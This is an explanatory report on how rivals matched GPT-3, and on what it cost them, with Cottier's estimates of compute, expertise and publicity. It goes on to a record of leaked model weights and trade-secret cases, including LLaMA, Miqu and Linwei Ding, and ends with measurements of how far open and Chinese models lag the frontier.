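| April 2021 | PanGu-α | Huawei, Peng Cheng Laboratory and partners (China) | 207 |
| May 2021 | HyperCLOVA | Naver (South Korea) | 204 |
| August 2021 | Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs (Israel) | 178 |
| September 2021 | LaMDA-PT | Google | 137 |
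| October 2021 | Yuan 1.0 | Inspur (China) | 245 |
| October 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA | 530 |
| December 2021 | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu (China) | 260 |
| December 2021 | Gopher | DeepMind | 280 |
| February 2022 | GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | 20 |
| March 2022 | Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 |
| April 2022 | PaLM | Google | 540 |
| May 2022 | OPT-175B | Meta | 175 |
| July 2022 | BLOOM | BigScience, led by Hugging Face | 176 |
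| August 2022 | GLM-130B | Tsinghua University | 130 |

A model with more parameters isn't necessarily more capable. PanGu-α has more parameters than GPT-3, but its developers trained it on about 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 300 billion for GPT-3, and used about a sixth of the compute. Cottier was 90 per cent confident that it was clearly less capable. The team may have cut training short because it ran out of time or money, or hit a technical problem it couldn't fix before a deadline, but Cottier had no evidence to choose between these explanations.

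It is harder to tell whether HyperCLOVA matched GPT-3. Naver, the South Korean internet company, brought its new supercomputers into service in October 2020, five months after the GPT-3 paper, and announced the model in May 2021. One database lists its training compute as about a sixth of GPT-3's but cites no source. The standard approximation, six times parameters times tokens, gives about twice GPT-3's. Cottier estimated a 50 per cent chance that HyperCLOVA was at least as powerful as GPT-3.

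Yuan 1.0, from the large Chinese technology company Inspur, is a clearer case. Inspur used slightly more compute than OpenAI had used for GPT-3, and Cottier judged the model probably as good in Chinese as GPT-3 was in English, or a little better. Inspur had therefore roughly matched GPT-3 within 17 months of the GPT-3 paper. Baidu did much the same two months later, with some computing support from the government-sponsored Peng Cheng Laboratory.

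All nine GPT-3-class models that came out before OPT-175B were incremental research rather than replications of GPT-3. AI21 Labs gave its model a larger vocabulary, the Chinese and Korean developers worked in their own languages, and Google and DeepMind built bigger models or trained them differently. A company that can afford to replicate a model usually gains more by building a new one. The new model can outperform the old one or serve different customers, and a journal or conference is more likely to accept a paper about it.

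### Why EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion

The only other openly declared attempt to replicate GPT-3 came from EleutherAI, a collective that independent researchers founded for that purpose. In February 2022 it released GPT-NeoX-20B. According to the paper *GPT-NeoX-20B*, this was the largest model of its kind that anyone could download at the time. But it was about a ninth the size of GPT-3 and performed significantly worse.

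Sid Black, who did most of the work, told Cottier that a lack of compute had stopped EleutherAI from making a GPT-3-class model. CoreWeave, a new cloud company, gave EleutherAI free use of its chips to test them and learn what customers training large models would need, but its supply was limited. EleutherAI (2022) described a year-long project held up by months of shipping delays from the chip shortage and by "aggressively boring debugging". Black thought there was a 40 to 50 per cent chance that the team had the skill to make a GPT-3-class model and lacked only the hardware. Cottier suspected this was overconfident, since the team had never faced the problems that appear at full scale, and put the chance only at above 20 per cent.

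EleutherAI also shows how much a small group could learn for free. It had already trained a model with 6 billion parameters and several smaller ones. Its members couldn't afford to search for good training settings at 20 billion parameters, so they based theirs on the ones OpenAI had published for GPT-3. Stella Biderman, the second-largest contributor, said they had spent a lot of time talking to researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, then took their best guess and "probably got a bit lucky".

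Groups trying to match GPT-3 mostly had to make for themselves whatever was not already available. Cottier estimated that the lack of published code for training at this scale delayed EleutherAI by two months, and the lack of a ready-made dataset by about four weeks. Meta then used EleutherAI's own dataset, the Pile, in the training data for OPT-175B.

### In what sense this was rapid

People often cite GPT-3 as an example of how quickly rivals copy an AI model, and for capability this is fair. Within 19 months of the GPT-3 paper, seven other models in its class were public, from companies in Britain and four other countries. At least one was clearly better than GPT-3. A well-funded competitor could eliminate OpenAI's advantage in a year or so once it decided to try.

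The description does not hold for replicas or open weights. The only replica took almost two years and was probably not good enough. People outside the big companies waited just as long for open weights of GPT-3's class, whereas a team at Brown University had put a full-size GPT-2 online in six months. The cost of training probably explains the difference. OpenAI withheld both models, but a university group with borrowed chips could afford to train only GPT-2.

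Keeping model weights private also gave some outsiders a motive to build substitutes, which OpenAI may not have wanted. Meta, EleutherAI and BigScience all cited the closed models as a reason for building open ones. Meta's researchers complained in *OPT* that developers who sold access to their models withheld the weights, which made the models difficult to study. The Brown team had given much the same reason in 2019. But the substitutes took long enough to build that OpenAI lost little.

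### Twelve million dollars and 1.7 million

Cottier, writing for Rethink Priorities, estimates that the compute for GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million and that OPT-175B's, two years later, cost $1.7 million, a sevenfold fall. The 90 per cent confidence intervals are $5 million to $33 million for GPT-3 and $1.5 million to $2.3 million for OPT-175B. Comparing opposite ends of these intervals gives a fall of between twofold and 22-fold. Including experiments and failed runs, Cottier puts the totals at about $49 million and $6 million.

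Better chips, and apparently better use of them, explain most of the sevenfold fall in cost. OpenAI used NVIDIA's V100, which peaks at 125 trillion operations a second. Meta used the A100, which peaks at 312 trillion and cost about the same to rent, so each dollar bought 2.5 times as much peak computing power. Meta also seems to have run its chips at 47 per cent of their peak speed, compared with 21 per cent for OpenAI, though developers don't all measure this in the same way. That difference would cut the cost by another factor of 2.2. Together, the two would account for a factor of 5.6, leaving a factor of about 1.3 unexplained.

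Open software accounts for part of that factor of 2.2, but its contribution can't be cleanly separated from that of the hardware. Meta used Megatron-LM, free code from NVIDIA for spreading one model over many chips. But the A100 also has two and a half times the memory of the V100, so Meta could split its model across fewer chips, which by itself would help keep them busy. Cottier thought the free tools helped more by reducing the skill needed than by saving money.

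Better training rules contributed nothing to this particular fall because they arrived too late. DeepMind published them in March 2022, after Meta had finished training. They take the form of an equation for a model's prediction error *L*, given its number of parameters *N* and the number of tokens *D* in its training:

*L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28*

The equation's first term is error that no amount of training removes. The second is the error from having too small a model, and the third is the error from training on too little text. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the second term is 0.06 and the third is 0.25. OpenAI had therefore built a model far too large for the amount of text it was trained on. According to the equation, a model with 15 billion parameters trained on 1.17 trillion tokens would have the same total error of 2.00.

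Compute is roughly *6ND*, so the smaller model needs about 1.05 × 10^23 operations instead of 3.15 × 10^23, a saving of two-thirds. Training a GPT-3 equivalent would then cost about $290,000 on owned chips, or just under $1 million on chips rented at full price. Cottier acknowledges that equal prediction error doesn't guarantee equal usefulness. Still, the threefold and sevenfold savings multiply to a 21-fold gain, which is not far from the 18-fold gain expected from two years at the trend rate of 4.2 times a year, though the intervals are so wide that the agreement may be luck.

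### Money and the people to spend it well

Cottier judged that compute was the main obstacle for followers, with expertise second. Every developer that succeeded could spend between $1 million and $10 million on compute. This was about 16 times what it paid in salaries, though the interval on that ratio runs from 3 to 81. Followers had no major algorithm left to discover once OpenAI had published its paper.

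Salary figures understate how much of an obstacle expertise was. Training a model across hundreds of chips is a different skill from designing one, and universities had trouble hiring people who had it. One researcher told Cottier that a newcomer needs enough compute to train the model several times, because the first attempt will probably fail. Apart from the BLOOM project, which gathered volunteers from many institutions, only laboratories with teams of ten or more had trained such a model.

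A developer can replace some expertise with money, and Cottier worked out a rough rate of exchange. A project's compute budget *B* is

*B = P × K × r / U*

where *P* is the list price of one perfectly efficient training run, about $820,000 for GPT-3 on rented A100s. *K* is the total compute divided by what the final run uses, so a team that makes many mistakes has a high *K*. The share of the list price that the team really pays is *r*, and *U* is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that it achieves.

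A top laboratory might need only as much compute for experiments as for the final run (*K* = 2), own its chips (*r* = 0.3) and use half their peak speed (*U* = 0.5), which would bring the cost to about $1 million. A few less experienced people might need five times the final run's compute in total, rent chips at a discount (*r* = 0.63) and reach 30 per cent of peak speed, so the same model would cost them about $8.6 million. Allowing some margin, Cottier concluded that only three to seven laboratories could have trained it by May 2022 for $2 million. With $10 million, four people with two years' experience between them would have been enough, but they would have struggled to find that much money outside a large company.

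Some groups found sponsors instead. CoreWeave provided the chips that made GPT-NeoX-20B possible, and French research agencies gave the BLOOM project about €3 million worth of time on a public supercomputer. Cottier ranked sponsorship second among the factors that sped up followers, behind publicity and ahead of free software. Sponsorship let small groups reach in 2022 a level that the leaders had reached in 2020 and since surpassed.

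### What Google and DeepMind were missing

Google had the chips, engineers and data to build something like GPT-3 before OpenAI did, so none of this explains why the largest companies didn't build one first. Iulia Turc, who had worked on language models at Google, told Cottier that the company clearly had the resources but that it was unclear whether such a model would have been a priority. Rethink Priorities concluded that Google and DeepMind had not been convinced that these models would be so useful or that making them bigger would bring such predictable gains.

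Rivals could have read the scaling laws on which GPT-3 relied, which OpenAI published in January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper. The laws showed that a language model's error falls smoothly as its size, data and compute grow. Anyone could extrapolate the curves, but many people expected the improvement to slow, and GPT-3 itself was more persuasive than the curves. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3, most observers were surprised that the jump in size brought no diminishing returns.

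The order in which the big laboratories matched GPT-3 fits this explanation. DeepMind was already interested and did so seven months after its publication. Google had to change its mind first, and took an estimated 18 months to produce PaLM, the largest of these models at the time. If hardware had been the constraint, Google should not have finished after DeepMind, its sister company.

GPT-3 showed rivals that such a model could work, much as the bombing of Hiroshima showed the Soviet government that its own bomb would work. But the GPT-3 paper attracted little notice at first. OpenAI tried to avoid attention by discussing the model's weaknesses in the paper and not publishing the blog post that usually accompanied its big results. For about six weeks, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2 per cent of their later peak. Then OpenAI's first outside users began posting examples of what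 the model could do. Between 12 and 20 July 2020, tweets about it rose from almost none to about 900 every three hours, and the most popular ones showed GPT-3 writing working software.

Interest in GPT-3, measured as a share of all local Google searches, was highest in China. South Korea was second, at about a third of the Chinese level, and the United States was 17th. China and South Korea soon produced several of the early followers. The search figures are weak evidence, though, because few people in mainland China can use Google.

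Cottier named publicity as the biggest accelerating factor and estimated that GPT-3 brought forward the work at Google and DeepMind by six months, with an interval of 1 to 18 months. The estimate doesn't separate the effects of the July excitement, the paper, and what people at rival laboratories had heard privately. Turc, for one, had found GPT-3 impressive as engineering but not surprising. This is not the firmest of Cottier's findings, but the order of events supports it.

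### How long OpenAI could have waited

Cottier also estimates that, if OpenAI had published neither paper, anyone else would have taken the same six months to arrive at GPT-3's capabilities or at the scaling laws. Both six-month figures are a single judgement, so neither is evidence for the other.

Cottier first estimated when GPT-3 would have been expected to appear, based on the growth in training compute. The average trend gave a date 25 months later than the actual release, but adjusting for record-setting models being ahead of the average reduced the gap to 2 months. A researcher at another laboratory thought that GPT-3 had sped up rivals by about a year. Weighting these three estimates at 30, 50 and 20 per cent gives 11 months. Cottier then lowered the figure to six months, mainly because the leading laboratories had been growing more interested in language models since 2018.

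Some evidence suggests that no other developer was close to finishing a GPT-3-class model when the GPT-3 paper came out in May 2020. No other developer announced one until Naver did a year later, and a year is ample time to build such a model from scratch. A rival that was nearly done in May 2020 should have published sooner.

OpenAI had already delayed publishing GPT-3. If it finished training in October 2019 and needed three months to test the model and write the paper, it could have published four months earlier than it did. By the same reasoning, DeepMind delayed the Gopher paper by nine months. Both companies seem to have delayed partly to slow the spread of powerful models. Irving said that DeepMind withheld Gopher's code and weights to limit the spread of things that could cause harm, and Cottier supposes that it delayed the paper for the same reason.

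A senior member of OpenAI recalled "white-knuckling it" during the delay, since a rival that published first would have taken the credit. Cottier's central estimate is that OpenAI could have waited another six months, but the low end of his interval is one month, and nobody at the company could have known which figure was right. Delaying publication also hides less from competitors than from the public. Staff at two leading laboratories told Cottier that word of unpublished work sometimes passes between them.

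### One author and one model

Nearly all these numbers are estimates by one person, Cottier, who spent about 500 hours on the project and describes many of them as uncertain by a factor of ten. The confidence intervals are ranges Cottier would have been willing to bet on. Colleagues and outside readers commented on the drafts, but the correction about OPT-175B came from readers after publication. It changed the answer to one of the study's main questions.

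GPT-3 may also have been unusually hard to copy. OpenAI announced its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022, and by August anyone could download Stable Diffusion, a similarly capable rival from much smaller developers. Training Stable Diffusion took about a sixth of GPT-3's compute, on newer chips, so it may have cost about 1/36 as much. When a reader raised this example, Cottier guessed that the probabilities for the study's broader claims would shift by about 20 percentage points if the language-model cases did not generalize.

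Private models are missing as well. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Its staff included people who had built GPT-3, and the company could have matched the model privately. One reader guessed that it had done so by mid-2021.

Cottier left out leaks and espionage because no case had come up in the research and two people who worked on security at Anthropic could not think of a real theft either. The weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked a few months after the study appeared.

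## Leaked weights and stolen secrets: the incident record

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, the largest with 65 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) presents them as models that researchers without large computing facilities could study. Anyone could read the paper, but Meta gave out the weights case by case to researchers at universities, laboratories and public bodies, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Meta had released OPT-175B in much the same way nine months earlier.

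LLaMA was a far better model to have than OPT. Azhar, Touvron and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLaMA* that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks and that the largest version was competitive with DeepMind's Chinchilla and Google's PaLM. DeepMind's training equation had predicted something close to this. Meta trained the 13-billion-parameter model on about a trillion tokens, for which the equation gives an error of 2.02, compared with 2.00 for GPT-3. The smaller model's weights take up 26 gigabytes, compared with 350 for GPT-3.

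On 3 March, a week after the announcement, someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which users download from one another, so there was no central copy to delete. Meta sent takedown notices to some websites that carried copies. It told The Verge that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but that it stood by its release strategy. It kept approving researchers.

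Three months later two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They complained that Meta's vetting seemed to have been minimal and that the full model was online within days (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse*, 2023). In the letter, they asked how Meta had assessed the risks of the release and what it had done to prevent abuse (U.S. Senate, 2023). Their fears included spam, fraud, malware and harassment. Zuckerberg would not comment on the letter, according to VentureBeat, but he repeated that Meta favoured open science in its work on AI.

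On 18 July, six weeks after the letter, Meta itself released the successor, Llama 2. Anyone who accepted the licence could download it, and all but the very largest companies could use it commercially.

### What people did with the weights

At two bytes per weight, even the 13-billion model was too big for most home computers. On 10 March a Bulgarian programmer, Georgi Gerganov, published llama.cpp, a program that runs LLaMA on a laptop's ordinary processor. It can store each weight in four bits instead of sixteen, which shrinks the 13-billion model from 26 gigabytes to about 6.5 with little loss of quality. Within days, hobbyists were running the smallest LLaMA model, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card.

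Other people fine-tuned the model, training it a little further on small, specialized sets of examples. A technique called low-rank adaptation made this cheap and produced add-ons small enough to email. Each layer of the 13-billion-parameter model contains square tables of weights with *d* = 5,120 rows and columns, so retraining one full table means adjusting *d*² numbers, about 26 million. Low-rank adaptation leaves the table unchanged and trains two thin tables, one with *r* columns and the other with *r* rows, whose product is added to it. That takes 2*dr* numbers, or about 164,000 when *r* is 16, which is 160 times fewer.

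By April there were dozens of variants. The best known came from universities. Stanford, for example, trained Alpaca on the outputs of an OpenAI model. Meta had intended the weights for researchers like these, so they could have done the same work without a leak. Several teams published only the difference between their weights and Meta's, to respect the licence. The leak widened the audience for their work, because anyone with the torrent could add that difference to Meta's weights and run the result.

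### "We have no moat"

In early April a senior Google engineer, whom Fortune (2023) identified as Luke Sernau, circulated a document inside the company about what these outsiders were doing. An anonymous person shared it on a public chat server, and Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it on 4 May for the research firm SemiAnalysis as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. A moat, in the investor Warren Buffett's usage, is a lasting advantage that protects a business from competitors.

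Sernau thought that Google and OpenAI had been watching each other while open-source developers overtook them both. Within a few weeks, people working with LLaMA had solved problems that Google still considered unsolved, such as running a language model on a phone or adapting one to a user in an evening. Low-rank add-ons are cheap to train and can be combined, so many people could improve the same small model at once, while a company with a giant model had to wait months for its next training run. Sernau argued that customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good, and that secrecy was a weak defence because Google's researchers regularly left for competitors and took their knowledge with them. He therefore wanted Google to publish more and try to become the centre of the open community, a position Meta had acquired by accident.

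Patel and Ahmad said that they disagreed with the leaked Google memo and that it was one employee's opinion. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told The Verge in an interview that techyes republished that the memo was probably real but its conclusions were wrong, though he had not read it in detail. Willison (2023), in *Leaked Google document*, called the memo the most interesting piece of writing about language models in a while.

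The evidence that the free models were "about as good" was thin. Sernau's main example was Vicuna, a LLaMA variant from Berkeley and other universities that cost about $300 to train. Its makers tested it on 80 questions, with GPT-4 as the judge. A chatbot can do well on such a test by answering pleasantly and at length.

A bigger problem with the $300 is that it covers only fine-tuning, while Meta had paid for the far more expensive training of the base model. According to Meta's paper, the 13-billion-parameter model took about 135,000 GPU-hours on A100 chips. At one or two dollars an hour, that is $135,000 to $270,000 for the final run alone, and the 65-billion-parameter model took more than seven times as many hours. The community could go on improving its models for a while by fine-tuning, but to keep up with the frontier it needed someone rich to supply a new base model every year or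 so. Sernau was right that a company might choose to do this, but the memo gives much less reason to think that outsiders could manage without such a company.

### Whether the leak shortened a lead

Meta was well behind OpenAI when LLaMA leaked, so nobody could catch OpenAI by downloading the model. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, eleven days after the torrent appeared, and had finished training it the previous August. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the largest LLaMA scored 63.4 per cent and GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent.

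A laboratory able to train its own models gained little from the leaked weights, and probably found Meta's paper more useful. The paper, which had been online for a week when the torrent appeared, gave the design, the data sources and the amount of training, and Meta had used only public datasets.

The LLaMA leak changed things only for people who could run a model but could not afford to train one. Going by publication dates, the general public waited 26 months for a model at GPT-3's level, if one accepts that BLOOM was comparable. The wait for Chinchilla's level was about a year, from DeepMind's paper in March 2022 to the LLaMA torrent. The wait shortened mostly because Meta trained LLaMA and shared it with researchers, and the leak only extended that access to the public.

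The LLaMA leak brought forward public access to comparable models by between two and four and a half months, assuming that later releases would have happened on the same dates without it. In early May 2023 the American company MosaicML released MPT-7B, which it rated about equal to the smallest LLaMA and allowed anyone to use commercially. By the end of that month a government institute in Abu Dhabi had released Falcon-40B, a rough match for the larger versions. Llama 2 followed in July.

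Without the LLaMA leak, the open models that followed might not have been released. Some developers built them because LLaMA had shown strong demand while its licence still kept businesses from using it. Meta may also have been more willing to open Llama 2 after outsiders improved its software for free, and there was little point in vetting applicants when a similar model was already widely available. On the other hand, Meta had been giving models to researchers since OPT, and some of its senior scientists had long argued for openness. If the leak did tip Meta's decision, its indirect effect was much larger than the few months it saved, since Meta then released several more generations of weights. I would not rely much on that possibility, and no public evidence settles it.

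### Other leaked weights

A smaller leak came earlier, in October 2022, when an intruder took the source code and image models of NovelAI, a subscription service for AI-written stories and anime pictures. The files were soon on public torrents, and hobbyists blended the leaked weights into many of their own anime models. Free competitors clearly gained from this leak, but they gained only a good drawing style, because NovelAI had built its image model on Stable Diffusion, an image generator that was already open.

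In late January 2024 an anonymous user posted a language model called Miqu on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. People who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of models from Mistral, a French developer that sold access to its best models. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an older model. Mistral had made that model by retraining Llama 2, whose weights Meta had given away six months before the leak. Mensch did not demand the removal of the leaked weights and jokingly suggested that the poster credit Mistral. The company announced a stronger model, Mistral Large, in February.

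The largest version of Llama 3.1 also appeared on a torrent in July 2024, one day before Meta released it to everyone.

LLaMA and Miqu both leaked through outsiders who had received copies from the developer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly keep their best weights on their own servers or those of a few cloud partners, which leaves far fewer people able to leak them. This probably explains why the leaked models have all been some way behind the frontier.

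No confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights appears to have become public by early December 2026. American officials made two prominent accusations of copying that year, both about distillation. In April the White House accused mostly China-based groups of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. In September three security agencies named six Chinese companies, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports. Officials eager to publicize copying would have had a motive to mention stolen weights too, though an intelligence agency that knew of such a theft might prefer to hide how it knew.

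### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

The best-documented theft of secrets from a leading AI company involved the machines that train models. Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's own AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer.

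While still working at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's. Prosecutors charged him in 2024, and in January 2026 a jury in San Francisco found him guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government.

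The two sides disagreed about what the files were worth. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reports the prosecution's claim that they would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a machine that had taken Google over ten years to develop. Ding's lawyer replied that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, and added that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents and that some of the contents were already in public patents. If the defence was right about access, a foreign intelligence service would have had a very large number of employees to approach.

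In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions and let the theft convictions stand. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as finding only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" and no sign that Ding meant to give it the secrets. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) puts the additional fine at $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts it at $25,000.

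Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, three related companies and the start-up programme that had given Zhisuan seed money. China's commerce ministry responded that the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

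It is unclear whether anyone besides Ding ever received the files. Axios said he had been indicted for sharing the secrets with two Chinese companies, but the Justice Department, describing the verdict, said he copied the files to his own account and computer and mentioned no handover. According to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), the State Department said Zhisuan "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" the theft. Because Ding founded Zhisuan, the company can meet the first half of that description without having used any of the files. No public account of the case names a model trained with the help of Google's documents. Zhisuan could not have used the chip designs without a factory to make the chips.

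### The intrusion at OpenAI

In early 2023 a hacker stole details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report. OpenAI told its staff and board that April. It did not tell the public or the FBI, and considered the hacker a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, adds that OpenAI did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners.

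Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI, afterwards sent the board a memo saying the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024 (Fortune, 2024) and has said that the memo was not the reason.

Nobody has shown that the stolen details reached a rival. They could still have been valuable, since some algorithmic insights are short enough to fit in a forum post. At the time, OpenAI was about to launch GPT-4, and it deliberately left the model's size and design out of the technical report.

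Those secrets may not have lasted long in any case. In July 2023 SemiAnalysis published what it described as GPT-4's architecture, training data and costs. OpenAI did not confirm the details, but if they were right, any competitor could have had them within four months of the launch by subscribing to the newsletter.

In October 2026 prosecutors charged a former engineer on OpenAI's product team with secretly recording executives' conversations about its AI technology, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. The charge is unproven, and any recordings would help a rival only if the rival obtained them.

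### Suits over departing staff

Most employees who move between laboratories do so lawfully, and what they know is hard to separate from what they have taken. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, tried to make that distinction in court when it accused OpenAI of hiring away its staff and encouraging them to bring confidential information, including source code.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (Brittain, 2026) quotes her as saying that xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI induced the thefts, or that the former employees "used any stolen trade secrets once employed by OpenAI". In June she dismissed xAI's amended complaint and did not allow the company to amend it again. *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that she held that asking a new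 recruit to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft.

Both rulings addressed whether xAI's accusations, if true, would amount to a case against OpenAI. They did not decide what one engineer, Xuechen Li, took from xAI. The FBI has investigated Li, and Sarah Tishler, a lawyer at Beck Reed Riden, pointed out that a successful prosecution would change the question from whether there was a theft to what OpenAI knew about it.

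Apple's suit against OpenAI has even less to do with models. In July 2026 Apple accused OpenAI and two former Apple employees of taking trade secrets to help OpenAI enter consumer hardware. The Irish Times' *Apple sues OpenAI and two former employees for alleged theft of trade secrets* (2026) mentions dozens of confidential hardware files. OpenAI countersued in November, accusing Apple of stealing secrets itself and of intimidating staff who wanted to leave. It said 400 employees had left Apple for OpenAI, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026).

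In both suits the alleged recipient is OpenAI, the company that most others were trying to catch. If xAI's code had helped OpenAI, it would more likely have lengthened a lead than shortened one.

### Thefts that nobody noticed

All these cases became public because someone had a reason to reveal them. The people who leaked LLaMA and Miqu wanted everyone to have the weights. Two people familiar with the OpenAI intrusion talked to a reporter more than a year after the company had told its staff. Ding worked in California, where prosecutors could arrest him, and his employer cooperated. The thefts that would shorten a lead most are the least likely to become known, because a spy who supplies weights to a single laboratory abroad has no wish to publish them, may never appear in an American court, and may leave the victim unaware or too embarrassed to speak.

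A small calculation gives some idea of how little the silence proves. Suppose that there have been *M* thefts of frontier weights and that each has a chance *q* of having become public by now, independently of the rest. The chance that the public would know of none is

*(1 − q)^M*

If half of such thefts come to light, five of them would all stay hidden only 3 per cent of the time, so the lack of known cases would be good evidence that there had been few or none. If only one in ten comes to light, ten thefts would all stay hidden 35 per cent of the time. Nobody knows what share actually comes to light. It is presumably lower for recent thefts, since thefts can take a long time to uncover. Historians needed decades to learn how much the Soviet Union had taken from the Manhattan Project.

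Trials give firmer evidence that secrets were taken, but prosecutors don't have to show that anyone gained from them. Ding argued before his trial that economic espionage requires the defendant to have disclosed the secrets, but Judge Chhabria rejected this, Courthouse News reported. The prosecution therefore didn't have to trace the documents to a rival's data centre, and a jury's verdict doesn't show whether they got there.

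How a thief uses stolen weights also affects whether anyone finds out. A company that sold access to a stolen model under its own name would run a serious risk of being caught, since strangers recognized Miqu from its answers within days. It would be safer to use the model privately, for research or to produce training material for its own model. The result would look much like distillation through a paid account, or like the company's own successful research. Stolen ideas are even harder to trace because several laboratories often arrive at the same method independently, and even the victim may be unable to tell whether a competitor stole the idea or developed it.

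## How far behind the followers have been: measurements of the gap

Anyone can test a model once it is on the market, so a follower's lag can be measured even when nobody knows what the follower copied, bought or stole. Most 2026 estimates of the lag for the best Chinese and open-weight models fall between four and eight months. A few are much shorter, and in July testers reached very different estimates for the same model. Testers also disagree about whether followers are getting closer. Differences in method explain much of the disagreement, so this section starts with the methods.

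A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a score at the end, and few benchmarks stay useful for long. Those that separated the models of 2023 are too easy for the models of 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gets round this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners can compare pupils who sat different papers as long as the papers overlap enough. According to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the index gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. A model's expected score is then an S-shaped curve, which can be written as

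*score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))*

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent, and a steep slope means the benchmark separates similar models sharply. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the known scores. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, has 130 points, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has 150.

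The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. Non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year.

### From points to months

There are two ways to turn such scores into a lag. Let *F(t)* be the best score any leader has reached by date *t*, and *S(t)* the follower's best score. Matching dates means looking for the last day *s* on which the leader was no better than the follower is now:

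*lag = t − s, where s is the last date with F(s) ≤ S(t)*

The alternative is to divide the distance in points by the frontier's usual pace, *g*:

*lag = (F(t) − S(t)) / g*

The two methods can give quite different results. Between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average 8 points behind the best closed one, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11. At 14 points a year, that gap is about seven months of progress. But when Epoch AI matches dates, it reports an average lag of four months for the same period.

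Most of the difference comes from a lenient rule about what counts as catching up. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculates them many times from randomly resampled benchmark results. An open model counts as having caught up with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. If the open model's central score has to be higher, the lag grows from four months to six.

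One case helps explain the remaining month. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.0. The American frontier had stood at 150.3 until 18 November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.1. Strict date matching puts Kimi K2.6 five months behind. The best American model on sale when Kimi K2.6 came out was 7.5 points ahead, which is six and a half months at the usual pace. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7. That widened the distance to 10.7 points, or more than nine months, while the date-matched lag grew by three days.

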